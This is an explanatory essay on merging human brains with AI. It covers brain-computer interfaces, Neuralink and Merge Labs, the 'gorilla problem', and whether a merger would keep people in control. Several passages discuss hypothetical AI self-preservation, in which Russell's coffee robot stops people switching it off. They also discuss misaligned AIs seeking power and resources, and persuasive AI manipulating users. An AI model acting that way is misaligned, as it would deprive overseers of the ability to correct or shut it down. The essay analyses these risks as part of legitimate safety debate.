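# Merging human minds with AI: whether people would keep their agency or become irrelevant

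## What would it mean to merge a human mind with AI?

Merging a human mind with artificial intelligence (AI) would mean joining a person's brain to an AI system so closely that the two could count as one mind. Nobody has done this. Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans* describes "the Merge", Silicon Valley's name for the idea that people and machines will one day fuse as brains are linked to computers and the AI that runs on them. Most supporters expect AI to outdo people at nearly every kind of mental work, and they hope that a person joined to such a system could keep pace with it and keep some control over it. Critics reply that the human part would slow the system down, add nothing to it and lose control.

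Most proposals start from the brain-computer interface (BCI), a device that turns brain activity into commands for a machine or sends signals from a machine into the brain. Some paralysed people already use BCIs every day to move a cursor or type, but this is far from sharing a mind with a computer.

### How a brain-computer interface works

Neurons signal to one another with brief electrical pulses, called spikes, which an electrode can pick up if it is close enough. The N1 implant from Neuralink, a company Elon Musk co-founded, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 threads, which are too fine to insert by hand, so a surgical robot inserts them. The implant is about the size of a large coin and sits in the skull. According to the news agency AP, the threads run into a region of the brain that controls the intention to move. Chips in the implant process the signals and send them wirelessly to an app.

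A program in the app, called the decoder, turns the spikes into commands. It measures how often they occur within a short window of time, according to Signals Blog, a Canadian science blog. The decoder must first be calibrated for each user, who imagines moving a hand left, right, up and down while the software records which pattern of spikes goes with each movement.

Suppose that one electrode picks up 40 spikes a second when the user imagines moving right and 10 when she imagines moving left, and that a second electrode shows the reverse. A simple decoder computes the cursor's speed to the right as a weighted sum of the firing rates:

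v = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

Here each r is the rate at one electrode and each w is a weight. Calibration finds the weights that best reproduce the movements the user was imagining. With two electrodes and weights of +1 and −1, rates of 37 and 12 give 25, and the cursor goes right. Rates of 11 and 38 give −27, and it goes left. A real decoder does a similar calculation with hundreds of noisy signals, often using more elaborate mathematics. The user then watches the cursor and corrects it, as anyone does with a mouse. The implant sends nothing back into her brain, so she relies on sight for feedback.

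Ultrasound, the high-frequency sound that hospital scanners use, can read brain activity without electrodes. It detects the small changes in blood flow that follow when neurons become active, and a decoder can work from those changes instead of from spikes. The probe does not have to pierce brain tissue, though bone blocks much of the sound. The signal is also delayed, because blood flow responds more slowly than neurons fire.

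All of this is reading, which means recording neural activity. Writing, which means stimulating neurons to change what they do, is a different problem. Chao gives an example of each in an article for the research organisation Biohub. About 20 years ago, neuroscientists recording from electrodes in the medial temporal lobe, a region that matters for memory, found human cells that responded only to photos of Jennifer Aniston. Optogenetics, a technique for switching neurons on or off with beams of light, arrived in the early 2000s and made a form of writing possible. By activating particular neurons or circuits in mice, researchers have enhanced some memories and removed others.

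Nobody has shown that thoughts can be written into a person by reversing the methods used to read them. A decoder can work from a rough correlation between neural firing and intention because the user sees its mistakes and compensates for them. A device that writes thoughts has to produce activity that the brain will interpret as a specific meaning. An engineer who finds a cell that fires at photos of an actress still doesn't know how to give someone the thought that she has a new film out.

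Writing signals into the human nervous system is still coarse. Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses into the brain to reduce the tremor of Parkinson's disease, and cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve so that deaf people can make out speech. Neuralink plans an implant called Blindsight for people with impaired vision, which would have to write something like an image. Tesla Mag, an enthusiast site that tracks the company's announcements, had found no date for a human trial by the end of October 2026.

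### The state of the field in December 2026

Neuralink's trials are small but growing quickly. Reuters reported 21 participants worldwide in January 2026, up from 12 the previous September. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the company counted more than 30 by 25 November. Seven patients are taking part in the British study, which *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre) describes as an early feasibility study of the implant's safety and function.

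Neuralink's *Restore independence through clinical trials*, a page for prospective participants, lists two active trials. One tests hands-free control of a computer and a robotic arm by people with quadriplegia caused by a spinal cord injury, a brain stem stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement. The other aims to turn the thoughts of people with severe speech impairment into a spoken voice. Both trials have a medical purpose, and neither is for healthy people who want to think faster. The company's mission statement includes a longer-term ambition to "unlock human potential tomorrow", alongside restoring autonomy to patients today.

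On 25 November 2026 Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved a further trial, LINK, for people with ALS. The company calls it the first pivotal trial of an implantable brain-computer interface in the United States. TechRadar's *Neuralink's brain-computer interface chip is progressing to an FDA-approved trial* describes a pivotal trial as a later-stage study of safety and effectiveness on the way to full approval. LINK will test how well patients control digital devices, with the emphasis on independence in daily life, and how safe and reliable the implant is over the long term, according to Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026). Neuralink did not say how many people it will enrol or how long the trial will run.

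The company is the only source for the news of LINK. At the time of Neuralink's first implant in 2024, the FDA told AP that it cannot confirm or disclose information about a particular study of this kind. Permission to run a trial also doesn't allow a company to sell its device. Neuralink describes its devices as investigational and says that no regulator has approved them. China may be ahead on this one point. TechRadar reports that a Chinese implant is already on the market, a simpler device that helps people with impaired movement control a robotic glove.

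Merge Labs is a company named after the idea of merging. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said on 15 January 2026 that it was joining the company's seed round, its first round of outside investment. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience", and Merge Labs uses nearly the same words on its hiring page. Three of the founders, Mikhail Shapiro, Tyson Aflalo and Sumner Norman, are brain-computer interface (BCI) researchers. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, is also a co-founder, "in a personal capacity".

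OpenAI did not say how much it put into Merge Labs, but Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman raises $252 million for brain computer interface venture* puts the total raised at $252 million. Merge Labs intends to replace electrodes with molecules that connect with neurons, and to send and receive information with methods such as ultrasound. It wants to increase the bandwidth and brain coverage of BCIs by several factors of ten while making them much less invasive. These are research aims, and Tom's Hardware described the company as still in an early research phase. Its goal is more relevant to a merger than Neuralink's current, modest one, but Neuralink already has patients, while Merge Labs still has to invent its method.

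### Four degrees of coupling

People already work with AI, so a merger would be the closest form of an existing relationship. A person and an AI working together, however loosely, form a hybrid, and hybrids can be usefully divided into four degrees of closeness.

The loosest form of merging is using AI through a screen. An accountant types a question about a tax rule into a chatbot, reads the answer, doubts it and looks up the rule. Everything that passes between her and the chatbot goes through her eyes and fingers, and she can close the laptop. Very large numbers of people already use AI this way every day.

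Shared control through an implant is closer to a merger, because the software infers what the user wants and carries out part of the action. For example, a paralysed man steers a robotic arm towards a cup by imagining the reach. The software works out from the direction that he wants the cup, shapes the grip and closes the fingers. Research laboratories have run such arms with volunteers, so shared control exists, though only for a small number of people. It can also be hard to separate translating a command from completing it. Speech decoders commonly use a language model to choose the most likely words when the signal is unclear, so some of the sentence comes from the model. OpenAI expects more of this, with interfaces that use AI to interpret intent from limited and noisy signals.

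An AI module that takes part in thinking would be a much larger step. An architect picturing a roof would know the load on each beam the way she knows seven times eight, without typing a question or reading a screen. The device would have to read a half-formed idea, do the calculation, and write the result back in a form her brain could use. Today's implants mostly read intended movements, including those of speech. Computers can easily do the calculation, but nobody can write the result back, and no such module exists as of December 2026. It would also remove the moment when a user can doubt an answer, as the accountant doubted the chatbot, unless the designers found a way to mark which thoughts came from the machine.

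The most extreme form of merging is the gradual replacement of brain tissue. In one thought experiment, a man loses a pea-sized patch of cortex to a stroke and receives an artificial patch that does the same job. Some years later he has the neighbouring patch replaced, then another, until little of the original brain remains. Nobody has built a device that takes over all the inputs and outputs of even a small piece of human cortex. Cochlear implants do replace a lost function, but they stand in for the damaged inner ear rather than brain tissue.

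Only the thinking module and the replaced brain would be mergers in the sense that advocates and critics argue about. Most of the evidence comes from chatbots and from implants that let people move cursors, so it may not apply well to those two cases.

### Agency, control and relevance

Merge Labs wants to maximise agency, and Neuralink wants to restore autonomy. Words like these cover several things that usually go together but might not in a merger, just as a taxi passenger has some of them without the others.

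A woman taking a taxi to the railway station has agency, the capacity to form one's own goals, act on them and revise them. She decided to visit her brother, she hailed the cab, and she can still change her mind on the way.

Control is the degree to which outcomes would have differed had the person's considered wishes differed. A person can have a lot of control over one outcome and little over another. A taxi passenger controls her destination, because the car would have gone to the airport if she had wanted to go there. But she has almost no control over the lane, because the driver would probably have stayed where he was even if she had preferred the left-hand one. The definition refers to considered wishes because wishes can be manipulated. If the driver talks her into a hotel that pays him a commission, the car still goes where she says, but not where she would have chosen on reflection.

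The sense of agency is the feeling of being the author of an action. A toddler in the back seat who turns a toy steering wheel when the car turns may be sure that he is driving, though he has no control over the car. A woman who falls asleep in a car on the way to the station is in the opposite position, because the car is still going there because she wanted it to, but she feels nothing while she sleeps.

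Relevance is the difference a person's participation makes to what a system can achieve. A taxi passenger has little relevance, because the car is no faster and can reach no more places with her in it, unless she knows about a closed bridge that the driver has not heard of. The driver is highly relevant, since the car cannot move without him, but he does not choose where it goes. If software replaces him, as it has in robotaxis, he loses that relevance, but the passenger still controls the destination as long as the software goes where she asks.

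## Does the human rise above other primates show what AI would do to humans?

The case for merging with AI often starts from a fear that AI will do to people what people did to the other apes. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but people decide whether its forest becomes farmland or a national park.

Long before there were computers, writers worried that machines would overtake people. In Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country bans machinery after a civil war over it. Opponents of the machines had warned that people would come to rank as far below machines as animals rank below people. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, referred to the novel in a 1951 lecture and predicted that machines would at some stage take control. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell recounts both episodes and names the worry the "gorilla problem", which is whether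 humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world that includes much more intelligent machines.

### The argument step by step

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, had already made the comparison with gorillas. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds people in nearly all cognitive tasks, and Bostrom expects that human fate would depend on it as the fate of gorillas now depends on humans. Richard Ngo (2020), in *AGI safety from first principles*, calls his version the "second species" argument. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to do well at almost any task a person can do. All three versions share the same skeleton:

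1. Humans dominate the other apes because they have a cognitive advantage over them.
2. The fate of those apes therefore depends more on human choices than on anything the apes do.
3. AI could gain a comparable advantage over humans.
4. The fate of humans could therefore come to depend on AI.

Most people would agree that the other apes now depend on humans. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* reports that Bostrom sometimes contrasts how the two have fared, with humans dominating the planet and the other apes "at the edge of annihilation".

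It is also hard to rule out AI gaining a comparable advantage. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, asks what evidence could show that no physical arrangement of atoms can outperform the human brain. The gap might even be wider than the one between people and apes. Altman suggests in *The Merge* that an AI might find the differences between people and bonobos barely worth discussing. But Russell doesn't expect a single moment at which AI passes human intelligence, because abilities don't lie on one scale. A chess program, for example, plans very well but remembers nothing, while a search engine remembers very well but can't plan.

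The weakest step in the argument is from cognitive advantage to dependence. An AI could be far better than people at mathematics and still leave them in charge if it only answered their questions. Ngo supports this step with two further claims. He expects advanced AIs to be autonomous agents with long-term, large-scale goals, because many training environments reinforce goal-directed behaviour and the resulting goals will sometimes generalise to a larger scope. He also expects those goals to be misaligned by default, meaning they would differ from what people want. He argues that human desires are complicated and that the existing tools for shaping an AI's goals are inadequate.

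With those claims added, the argument depends less on the comparison with apes. Someone who doubts that AIs will have large goals of their own won't change their mind after hearing about gorillas. Joe Carlsmith opens his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* with the second-species argument. He likes it as a quick way to convey the risk but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

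### What sets humans apart from other apes

Human brains are about three times as large as those of the other great apes and use a lot of energy. An obvious explanation for human success is that a larger brain makes people better at thinking in general, so they remember more, learn faster and plan further ahead. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this against the rival explanation that humans evolved a specific talent for learning from other people and acquire most of their other abilities through it.

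The two explanations make different predictions about small children. If humans are simply more intelligent overall, a toddler should outperform an ape by about the same margin at everything. If humans are instead specialised for learning from others, there should be an age at which children handle objects no better than apes but are already much better at social tasks.

The researchers gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia, where they had grown up in close contact with people. None of the participants had seen the tests before, and each took three to five hours to finish them over several days. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a hidden reward when its container moved, judging which of two quantities was larger, or raking in food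 with a stick. Six were social, such as following someone's gaze or working out what a person was trying and failing to do.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward out of reach | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
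| Solving a problem after watching someone solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

Children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks overall, though the chimpanzees did much better on the task that involved using a stick. On the social tasks, the children gave about twice as many correct responses as either ape species, and the largest gap was in copying a solution.

Mongabay's *Toddlers have higher social cognition skills than apes* (2007) notes that the researchers picked an age at which children have about the same physical skills as chimpanzees, so the tie is not a finding about humans in general. Most of the apes were also several years older than the children. The unevenness of the children's abilities at that age is more informative, because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans are better at everything by the same amount.

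Another reason for caution is that humans designed and ran the tests, which might have put the apes at a disadvantage in the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues answer that earlier studies found no significant difference when apes dealt with their own species instead of humans, and that the children were shyer than the apes. They also concede that the human speciality might be broader than social skill: an ability to understand hidden causes, including other people's thoughts. The children did do better than the apes at some physical tasks that required reasoning about a hidden cause.

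Humans do seem to have a cognitive advantage over apes, but at age two and a half it looks more like a talent for learning from others than greater general intelligence. The researchers think that adults outperform apes so widely because they have spent years absorbing what their group knows, and that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human skills.

### Culture and the collective brain

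Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution at Harvard, goes further and argues that raw intelligence does not explain why humans succeeded. He explained his view in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*. About 70,000 years ago, several kinds of human lived across Eurasia, and one small group from the Near East then spread at the expense of the rest. Neanderthals had larger brains than the newcomers, who may have been less able as individuals. But DNA suggests that Neanderthals lived in very small groups and the newcomers in larger populations. Henrich thinks better connections between groups may have let the newcomers maintain more sophisticated tools, though he admits that nobody knows exactly why they prevailed.

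His examples from recent history are easier to check. European explorers repeatedly starved in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years, because they didn't know what the locals knew. Bitter cassava is a root crop that contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste but leaves enough poison to build up slowly in the body. It becomes safe only after a long sequence of steps that South American peoples developed. When the plant reached Africa, people ate it without the full treatment and developed goitre. A recipe like this can emerge without anyone understanding why it works, if families who prepare the root more thoroughly are healthier and their neighbours copy them.

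Henrich calls a population that learns from itself in this way a collective brain. A larger and better connected population produces more ideas and loses fewer of them. He describes how the Inuit spread from Alaska to Greenland with bows, dog sleds, boats and customs that kept distant groups in touch. They displaced the Dorset, who probably once had the better technology but had drifted apart and begun to lose it. Institutions can add to the effect. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) argue in *What Makes Us Smart* that political, legal and scientific institutions can turn "mindless mobs into wise crowds".

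If individual intelligence didn't put humans above other primates, a machine's intelligence alone might not make it dangerous. But a group can still lose everything to rivals who are no cleverer as individuals, if the rivals are better at accumulating and sharing what they know. The Inuit displaced the Dorset, for example, though both were human.

AI systems could be very good at that. A surgeon trains for more than ten years, and when she retires, her trainees have to start near the beginning. An AI system stores what it learned in training as a long list of numbers, which an engineer can copy to another computer like any other large file. Every copy then has the same skills. Turing had a similar thought in 1951, when he said that machines would be able to talk to one another "to sharpen their wits". Russell expects that any general-purpose AI could draw on everything that people know and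 can do.

Copying has limits. Someone has to discover a thing before anyone can copy it, and some discoveries are slow for reasons that have nothing to do with thinking. More computing doesn't speed up the build-up of cyanide in a person who eats badly prepared cassava, for example. Much know-how also never reaches the written record that AI systems learn from. When researchers asked Hadza hunters in Tanzania about their bows, the hunters understood some of the mechanics but could not say what would happen with a different wood, since they had only used the one they learned with. Henrich also thinks people underestimate how often new ideas begin as mistakes. A million identical copies of an AI might all repeat one mistake instead of making the variety of mistakes that a million people would.

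These limits would slow an AI down, but they also apply to people, so they don't show that humans would stay ahead. The cultural explanation implies that a single machine beating a single person at a reasoning test matters less than a population of machines learning faster than human society.

It also points to a difference that favours people. Gorillas can't read a medical journal, so they benefit from human medical discoveries only if a vet treats them. People share a language with the AI systems they build, and can add what those systems find out to their own knowledge. How much this helps depends on whether people can understand the explanations.

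### Apes never trained a human

The ancestors of gorillas gave rise to the human line by accident, as the Taipei Times (2024) points out, and had no say in what it became. People are building AI on purpose, so they can test a system before they release it, retrain it if it behaves badly, or decide not to build it at all. Bostrom regards this chance to "make the first move" as humanity's one advantage.

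Russell replies that choosing a machine's goal doesn't help people if they choose badly, and that they almost certainly will. He imagines asking a very capable system to reverse ocean acidification. It invents a catalyst that does so quickly, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nobody had told the system to preserve the oxygen, because nobody thinks to list everything they want to keep. King Midas made the same kind of mistake when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

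This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that designing a machine is the same as controlling it. It is weaker against Bostrom, who claimed only that people have a chance to get things right. Russell also thinks they have that chance, and he proposes machines that remain uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to ask first and to accept correction. He might be wrong that this can work, but the ancestors of gorillas could not propose any safeguards against humans. That difference is real, and how reassuring it is depends on how well the engineering works.

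### Natural selection gave humans their drives

Humans inherited hunger, fear and a wish for territory from ancestors who survived because they had them. These drives led to much of the damage people have done to other apes, because people wanted the land and the meat. An AI system has no such ancestry. Its developers train it to write code or answer questions, and it is not obvious why it would care about staying in existence or want anything that people have.

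Russell answers that almost any goal can give a machine a reason to survive. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee, and which can predict the consequences of events, can work out that there will be no coffee if someone switches it off on the way to the kitchen. If it is capable enough, it will therefore stop people from switching it off, even without an instinct for self-preservation. Money and computing power are also useful for most goals, so Russell expects systems with very different goals to compete with people for them.

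The reasoning is sound for a machine that pursues one fixed outcome regardless of anything else. It is weaker for a system that also gives weight to obeying instructions, or one whose task takes only a few seconds. Russell's coffee robot and Ngo's long-term agents are both predictions about what kind of AI people will build. The history of apes can't show whether those predictions are right, because the same evolutionary process produced every ape.

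People also didn't need to hate gorillas to endanger them. A farmer who clears a hillside may never think about the gorillas there. An AI could similarly harm people as a side effect of doing something else, but only if it used things people need.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that there are many analogies besides humans and gorillas, and that the question is which is most likely to hold. One alternative it gives is mutualism, in which each species benefits the other. Dogs are an encouraging case because they live alongside a far more capable species and are very numerous. Herrmann and colleagues mention that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones, perhaps because people have selected them to live in human company. Still, mutualism can make dependence pleasant without giving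 the weaker species much control. A dog may have a very good life, but its owner decides where it lives and whether it has puppies.

### Intelligence is not the same as power

Power takes tools, allies, money and time as well as intelligence. A very intelligent person locked in a cellar can't do much, and the cleverest people in a country rarely run it. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of the objectives and actions of others, and by that definition the best thinker won't necessarily have the most of it. Humans needed a very long time to turn their advantage in intelligence into dominance. An AI that existed only as software would have to get people or machines to act for it in the physical world.

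AI might not need to seize control from people, because they are already handing over the work. Russell describes how airlines first used computers to draw up schedules, then to assign crews and book seats, and later to reroute planes and rebook passengers when something went wrong. Each step benefited the airline and most of its passengers, and the computers ended up making decisions that managers used to make. Chimpanzees never handed decisions to early humans, so people may be in a weaker position than the apes were in this respect.

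People can sometimes take back what they hand over. An airline could go back to planning its schedules by hand, though some flights would be delayed or cancelled. It would be much harder to switch off a system that ran the hospitals and the electricity grid, even if everyone agreed that it was making bad decisions. Butler's opponents of machinery expected a similar bondage to arrive "noiselessly and by imperceptible approaches".

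So intelligence turns into power only under certain conditions, and people have some influence over those conditions. For example, they can keep the means to run essential services without AI, or limit what a system can do without a person's approval. But a company that takes these precautions may lose business to a rival that doesn't, which is one reason to doubt that everyone will take them.

### What the apes' history can show

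The history of humans and apes shows that a large gap in capability can leave the weaker party dependent on the stronger, but whether this happens with AI also depends on what goals AI systems have and how much people entrust to them. The history is also no guide to timing, because the human and chimpanzee lines separated about 6 million years ago and evolved over many generations, while engineers can change a machine in an afternoon.

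Some people hope to avoid ending up like the apes by merging with AI. The idea goes back to *Erewhon*, where a defender of the machines argues that they are extra limbs and so part of the human body. If apes' brains had been linked to human brains, what would have changed for the apes?

Suppose an implant connects a chimpanzee to a farmer who is about to clear her forest. If it only carries signals out of her brain, the farmer learns that she wants the fig trees to stay, which helps if he already cares what she wants. If it also carries his thoughts into her brain, she has to make sense of a mortgage and the price of palm oil. Perhaps the two become a single planner with the farmer's knowledge and some of the chimpanzee's desires, though a critic of merging would say that he plans just as well without her. He also has neighbours without implants and a bank loan to repay. It is unclear whether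 the fig trees would still be standing in ten years and, if they were, whether it would be because she wanted them there.

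## Why do some people expect a merger to keep humans in control?

Supporters of merging with AI hope it would keep humans in control for several reasons. A merger might make people intelligent enough to compete with AI, give people and AI the same interests, or simply let people tell AI what they want. Supporters often don't distinguish between these hopes, but each depends on different premises, and someone could accept one and reject the others.

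The philosopher Robert Long drew similar distinctions in 2021, when he asked how brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) might matter for AI. They could make people more intelligent, which he calls enhancement. They could join people to AI systems in a merger. Or they could give developers better data about how people think, which would help them build aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues what the people it serves want or value. Only the second is a merger, so a good reason to build BCIs isn't always a reason to merge with AI.

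### Keeping pace with AI

Some supporters of merging think enhanced people could keep up with AI. They assume that a device can make people much more capable, that people's abilities can go on rising as AI improves, and that people who match AI in ability won't lose control to it.

Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* (2024) that augmenting the brain is "likely the only way we'll be able to keep up" with the changes AI brings. He expects AI to change what the human mind can do, as writing did. Before writing, people had no way to keep track of their earlier thoughts, so long chains of reasoning were nearly impossible. He imagines everyone having an AI assistant, and later the equivalent of a company with ten, a hundred and then a thousand AI workers. He worries less about these workers attacking people than about people losing their grip on a world that changes faster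 than they can follow.

Ball doesn't think a merger has to involve surgery. His earphones already control how much of each outside noise he hears. Companies also sell headbands that monitor tired workers by electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. EEG signals are crude, but AI is good at interpreting such signals. Still, he admits that "we have no idea" whether these technologies will let people keep pace.

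In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, niplav's main reason for doubt is more specific. An interface may multiply a person's speed or intelligence by a fixed amount, while AI keeps improving. Suppose an implant lets an engineer check an AI's work ten times as fast, but the AI's output doubles every year. After four years there is sixteen times as much to check, so she has fallen behind. She could keep up only if implants improved as quickly as AI, or if AI stopped improving.

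Implants have not kept to such a schedule so far. In 2017 Elon Musk expected people without disabilities to be able to use one in about 8 to 10 years (between 2025 and 2027), depending on regulators and on how well the devices worked in patients. As of December 2026, Neuralink's trials still admit only patients. Teslarati's *Elon Musk explains what happens when AI outsmarts all of us* reports that in July 2026 he expected AI to surpass the combined intelligence of everyone on Earth within about five years. AE Studio, a software consultancy, set out in 2016 to fund BCIs that would increase human agency and make people capable enough to solve alignment. It later began working on alignment directly because AI was advancing so fast.

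Keeping pace with AI might not keep people in control. As niplav points out, if the engineer who checks an AI's work can buy an implant, so can the engineer who is trying to make the AI more powerful. Both would work faster, and the gap between them might stay the same.

### Making AI part of the person

Other supporters hope that people won't need to match AI if it shares their interests. Altman argues for this in *The Merge*, and his reasoning can be set out in four premises:

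1. Two species that want the same thing, when only one can have it, will come into conflict.
2. People and superhuman AI would both want to be the dominant species.
3. A merger would make them one team.
4. The members of that team would care about one another's well-being.

In Altman's argument, the protection for humans comes from the last premise, that members of the merged team would care about everyone else. He writes that people should all want such a team, but he doesn't explain why a merger would produce one. A shared bank account doesn't stop one spouse from gambling away a couple's money, and a merger might likewise leave one party able to harm the other.

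Musk described in more detail how a person and an AI could end up on the same side when the writer Tim Urban interviewed him for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future* (2017). This simplified account divides the brain into two layers. The limbic system produces feelings and urges such as fear and hunger, and the cortex, the folded outer sheet, does most of the thinking. Musk wants to add a third, digital layer by using an implant to connect the brain to an AI system that runs on distant computers and is customised for its owner.

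Elon Musk thinks an AI layer added to the brain could feel like part of the self, as the limbic system and cortex already do. "It's not some thing that you offload to, it's you," he told Tim Urban. A woman who wants lunch says that she is hungry, without attributing the hunger to her limbic system. Similarly, if her AI layer solved a problem, she would feel that she had solved it, and if its conclusions conflicted with her plan, she would feel undecided.

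Musk thinks human control depends on how fast the brain and AI can exchange information. If the link is slow, he expects AI to carry on without people, and he thinks it is more likely to turn on them the more separate it is from them. If the link is fast, he thinks billions of people, each joined to an AI, could make decisions about the future together. Urban adds that no one person could easily cause harm on a huge scale, because so many others would be just as powerful.

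Urban had trouble holding on to the idea that the AI would be him. It made sense to him one night as he reread Musk's words, but when he tried to explain it to a friend the next day, he was again thinking of the AI as something he would communicate with.

Much of what Musk describes is how a merger would feel, but whether people stay in control depends on what the AI would do. A smoker's craving feels like his own even if he has wanted to quit for years. An AI's suggestion could likewise feel like a person's own idea while serving the company that runs the AI. The person would then feel that he had made the choice, though he had little control over it. The limbic system's relationship with the cortex may also be a poor guide to a person's relationship with an AI far more capable than the cortex.

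The argument is also circular, as niplav points out. If the AI's goals differ from the person's, it has a reason to remove her power to interfere. If its goals already match hers, she doesn't need a merger to make them match. So merging can create the shared interests only if it changes the AI's goals.

Strad, a recent graduate who wrote about the merge on the Effective Altruism Forum, thinks it might keep humans in control because anchoring an AI to a person's thoughts and desires could align its motives with that person's more firmly than programming could. Children are a mildly encouraging comparison, since they pick up many of their parents' values from living with them, though not reliably. Strad describes the idea as an intuition and also asks whether being connected to a superintelligence would give people full control of it. Without an account of how the connection would shape the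 AI's goals, it's hard to see why the person wouldn't adopt the AI's goals instead.

Altman himself provides some evidence that it could. He thinks a merger could happen without electrodes, if everyone became "really close friends with a chatbot". In 2017 he believed this kind of merger had already begun. His examples were phones that tell people what to do and when, social media feeds that determine how they feel, and search engines that determine what they think. He had been badly addicted to the internet until he made an effort to resist.

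Altman may have been exaggerating, since people sometimes ignore their phones. But if these are early mergers, closeness has taken some control away from people. He notes that the algorithms optimise for what their creators tell them to, so a feed can take up a large part of someone's day without serving their interests. A close friendship with a chatbot could work the same way if the company behind it made money from long conversations.

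### Telling AI what people want

Better brain-computer interfaces might also help people control an AI that remains separate from them, by making it easier to avoid asking for something they don't actually want. This argument assumes that brain signals could convey people's wishes more fully or quickly than words do, and that an AI that understood those wishes would act on them.

Musk made a version of this argument in a September 2026 interview with China's state broadcaster, reported in 凤凰网's *马斯克：下一个10年押注人类带宽* (2026). He said that people would communicate too slowly even for a friendly AI that wanted to serve them, and that for the AI, talking to them would be like a person talking to a tree. He claimed that any technology that speeds up human communication would improve alignment, but conceded that present implants are far from the interface he has in mind.

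Ball is more interested in what people can't put into words. Much of what they know is tacit. A cook, for example, can tell when dough is ready but may struggle to explain how. An AI with access to brain data might use such knowledge and even describe a person's wishes better than she can. Ball imagines someone with a vague idea for an essay, whose AI detects the connections she has only half noticed and writes the essay in seconds. The essay could be very good, but she would have trouble saying whether it was the one she meant to write, because she had never worked that out.

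Long makes more concrete proposals for using brain data to train an AI. Developers could train a model to imitate a person's brain activity as well as her sentences, hoping it would learn to think about the sentences as she does. They could replace her yes or no to the model's answers with a richer signal of how she reacted. Or they could use the data to narrow down what she values when her words and behaviour fit several possibilities.

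Suppose a developer asks an AI to draft a letter telling a patient that his treatment has failed. A tester approves it because every sentence is accurate, but a brain recording might show that she winced at the second paragraph. The developer could use that recording to train the model to write more kindly, but someone would first have to establish which pattern of brain activity indicates a wince. Long also leaves open whether this would work much better than asking her to rate the letter from 1 to 10.

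These proposals only require reading from the brain, and Long thinks existing devices that need no surgery might be enough. They also don't require anyone to merge with AI. The tester can take off the headset, and people who have never worn one can use the model she helped to train. In 2023 a workshop group on BCIs and alignment still listed limited access to human data and a lack of testable hypotheses among the field's problems, according to Foresight Institute's summary, *Workshop Presentation Group 5*.

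Even if communication were perfect, the argument would still assume that an AI does what it knows people want. A con man may understand exactly what a widow wants and use that knowledge to take her savings. niplav also argues that someone at a keyboard can probably give an AI all the same feedback and instructions as someone with a brain-computer interface, only more slowly. If no kind of supervision yet makes an AI safe, speeding up the same supervision won't make it much safer.

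A fast link could also make it easier for an AI to influence its user. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) reports Musk's prediction in October that extremely persuasive superintelligences would overwhelm many people, possibly including him. He gave no evidence, but if he is right, writing signals into people's brains would be a poor way to protect them. Devices that only read brain signals avoid most of this danger, though an AI might still learn a good deal about human psychology from them.

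### What supporters want to preserve

People who favour a merger don't all want to preserve the same thing. In The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 222* (2024), Trent McConaghy, an entrepreneur who works on AI and blockchains, argues for speeding up BCI development as an answer to superintelligence. He expects AI to become at least a thousand times smarter than people, leaving them in the position of ants. He says slowing AI down won't work because a single country or company that refused could overtake everyone else. He also rejects the view that people should make way for AI as the next stage of evolution. He wants humanity to keep a role, and hopes that some of the minds that exist in a hundred years will have developed from human ones.

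People who expect a merger to keep humans in control are partly hoping that future minds will descend from human ones. That could happen without leaving anyone alive today in control. After a century of changes, a mind that began as human could want nothing that the original person wanted.

Ball cares most about individual choice. He thinks people should decide for themselves whether and how to merge, with little interference from government, and he hopes they will be able to opt out. His biggest worry is that they may not be able to. If merging is the only way to keep up, a lawyer would still be free to decline, but she might lose too many clients to merged lawyers to make a living.

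Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, comes closest to arguing that a merger would keep humans in control. Fortune (2023) describes his essay "My techno-optimism" as enthusiastic about most technology but cautious about AI. In it, he says he thinks that people using tools with their hands could not compete with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. According to FXStreet (2023), he suggests BCIs because they could cut the response time between people and machines from seconds to milliseconds, and so leave people with "meaningful agency" over the world.

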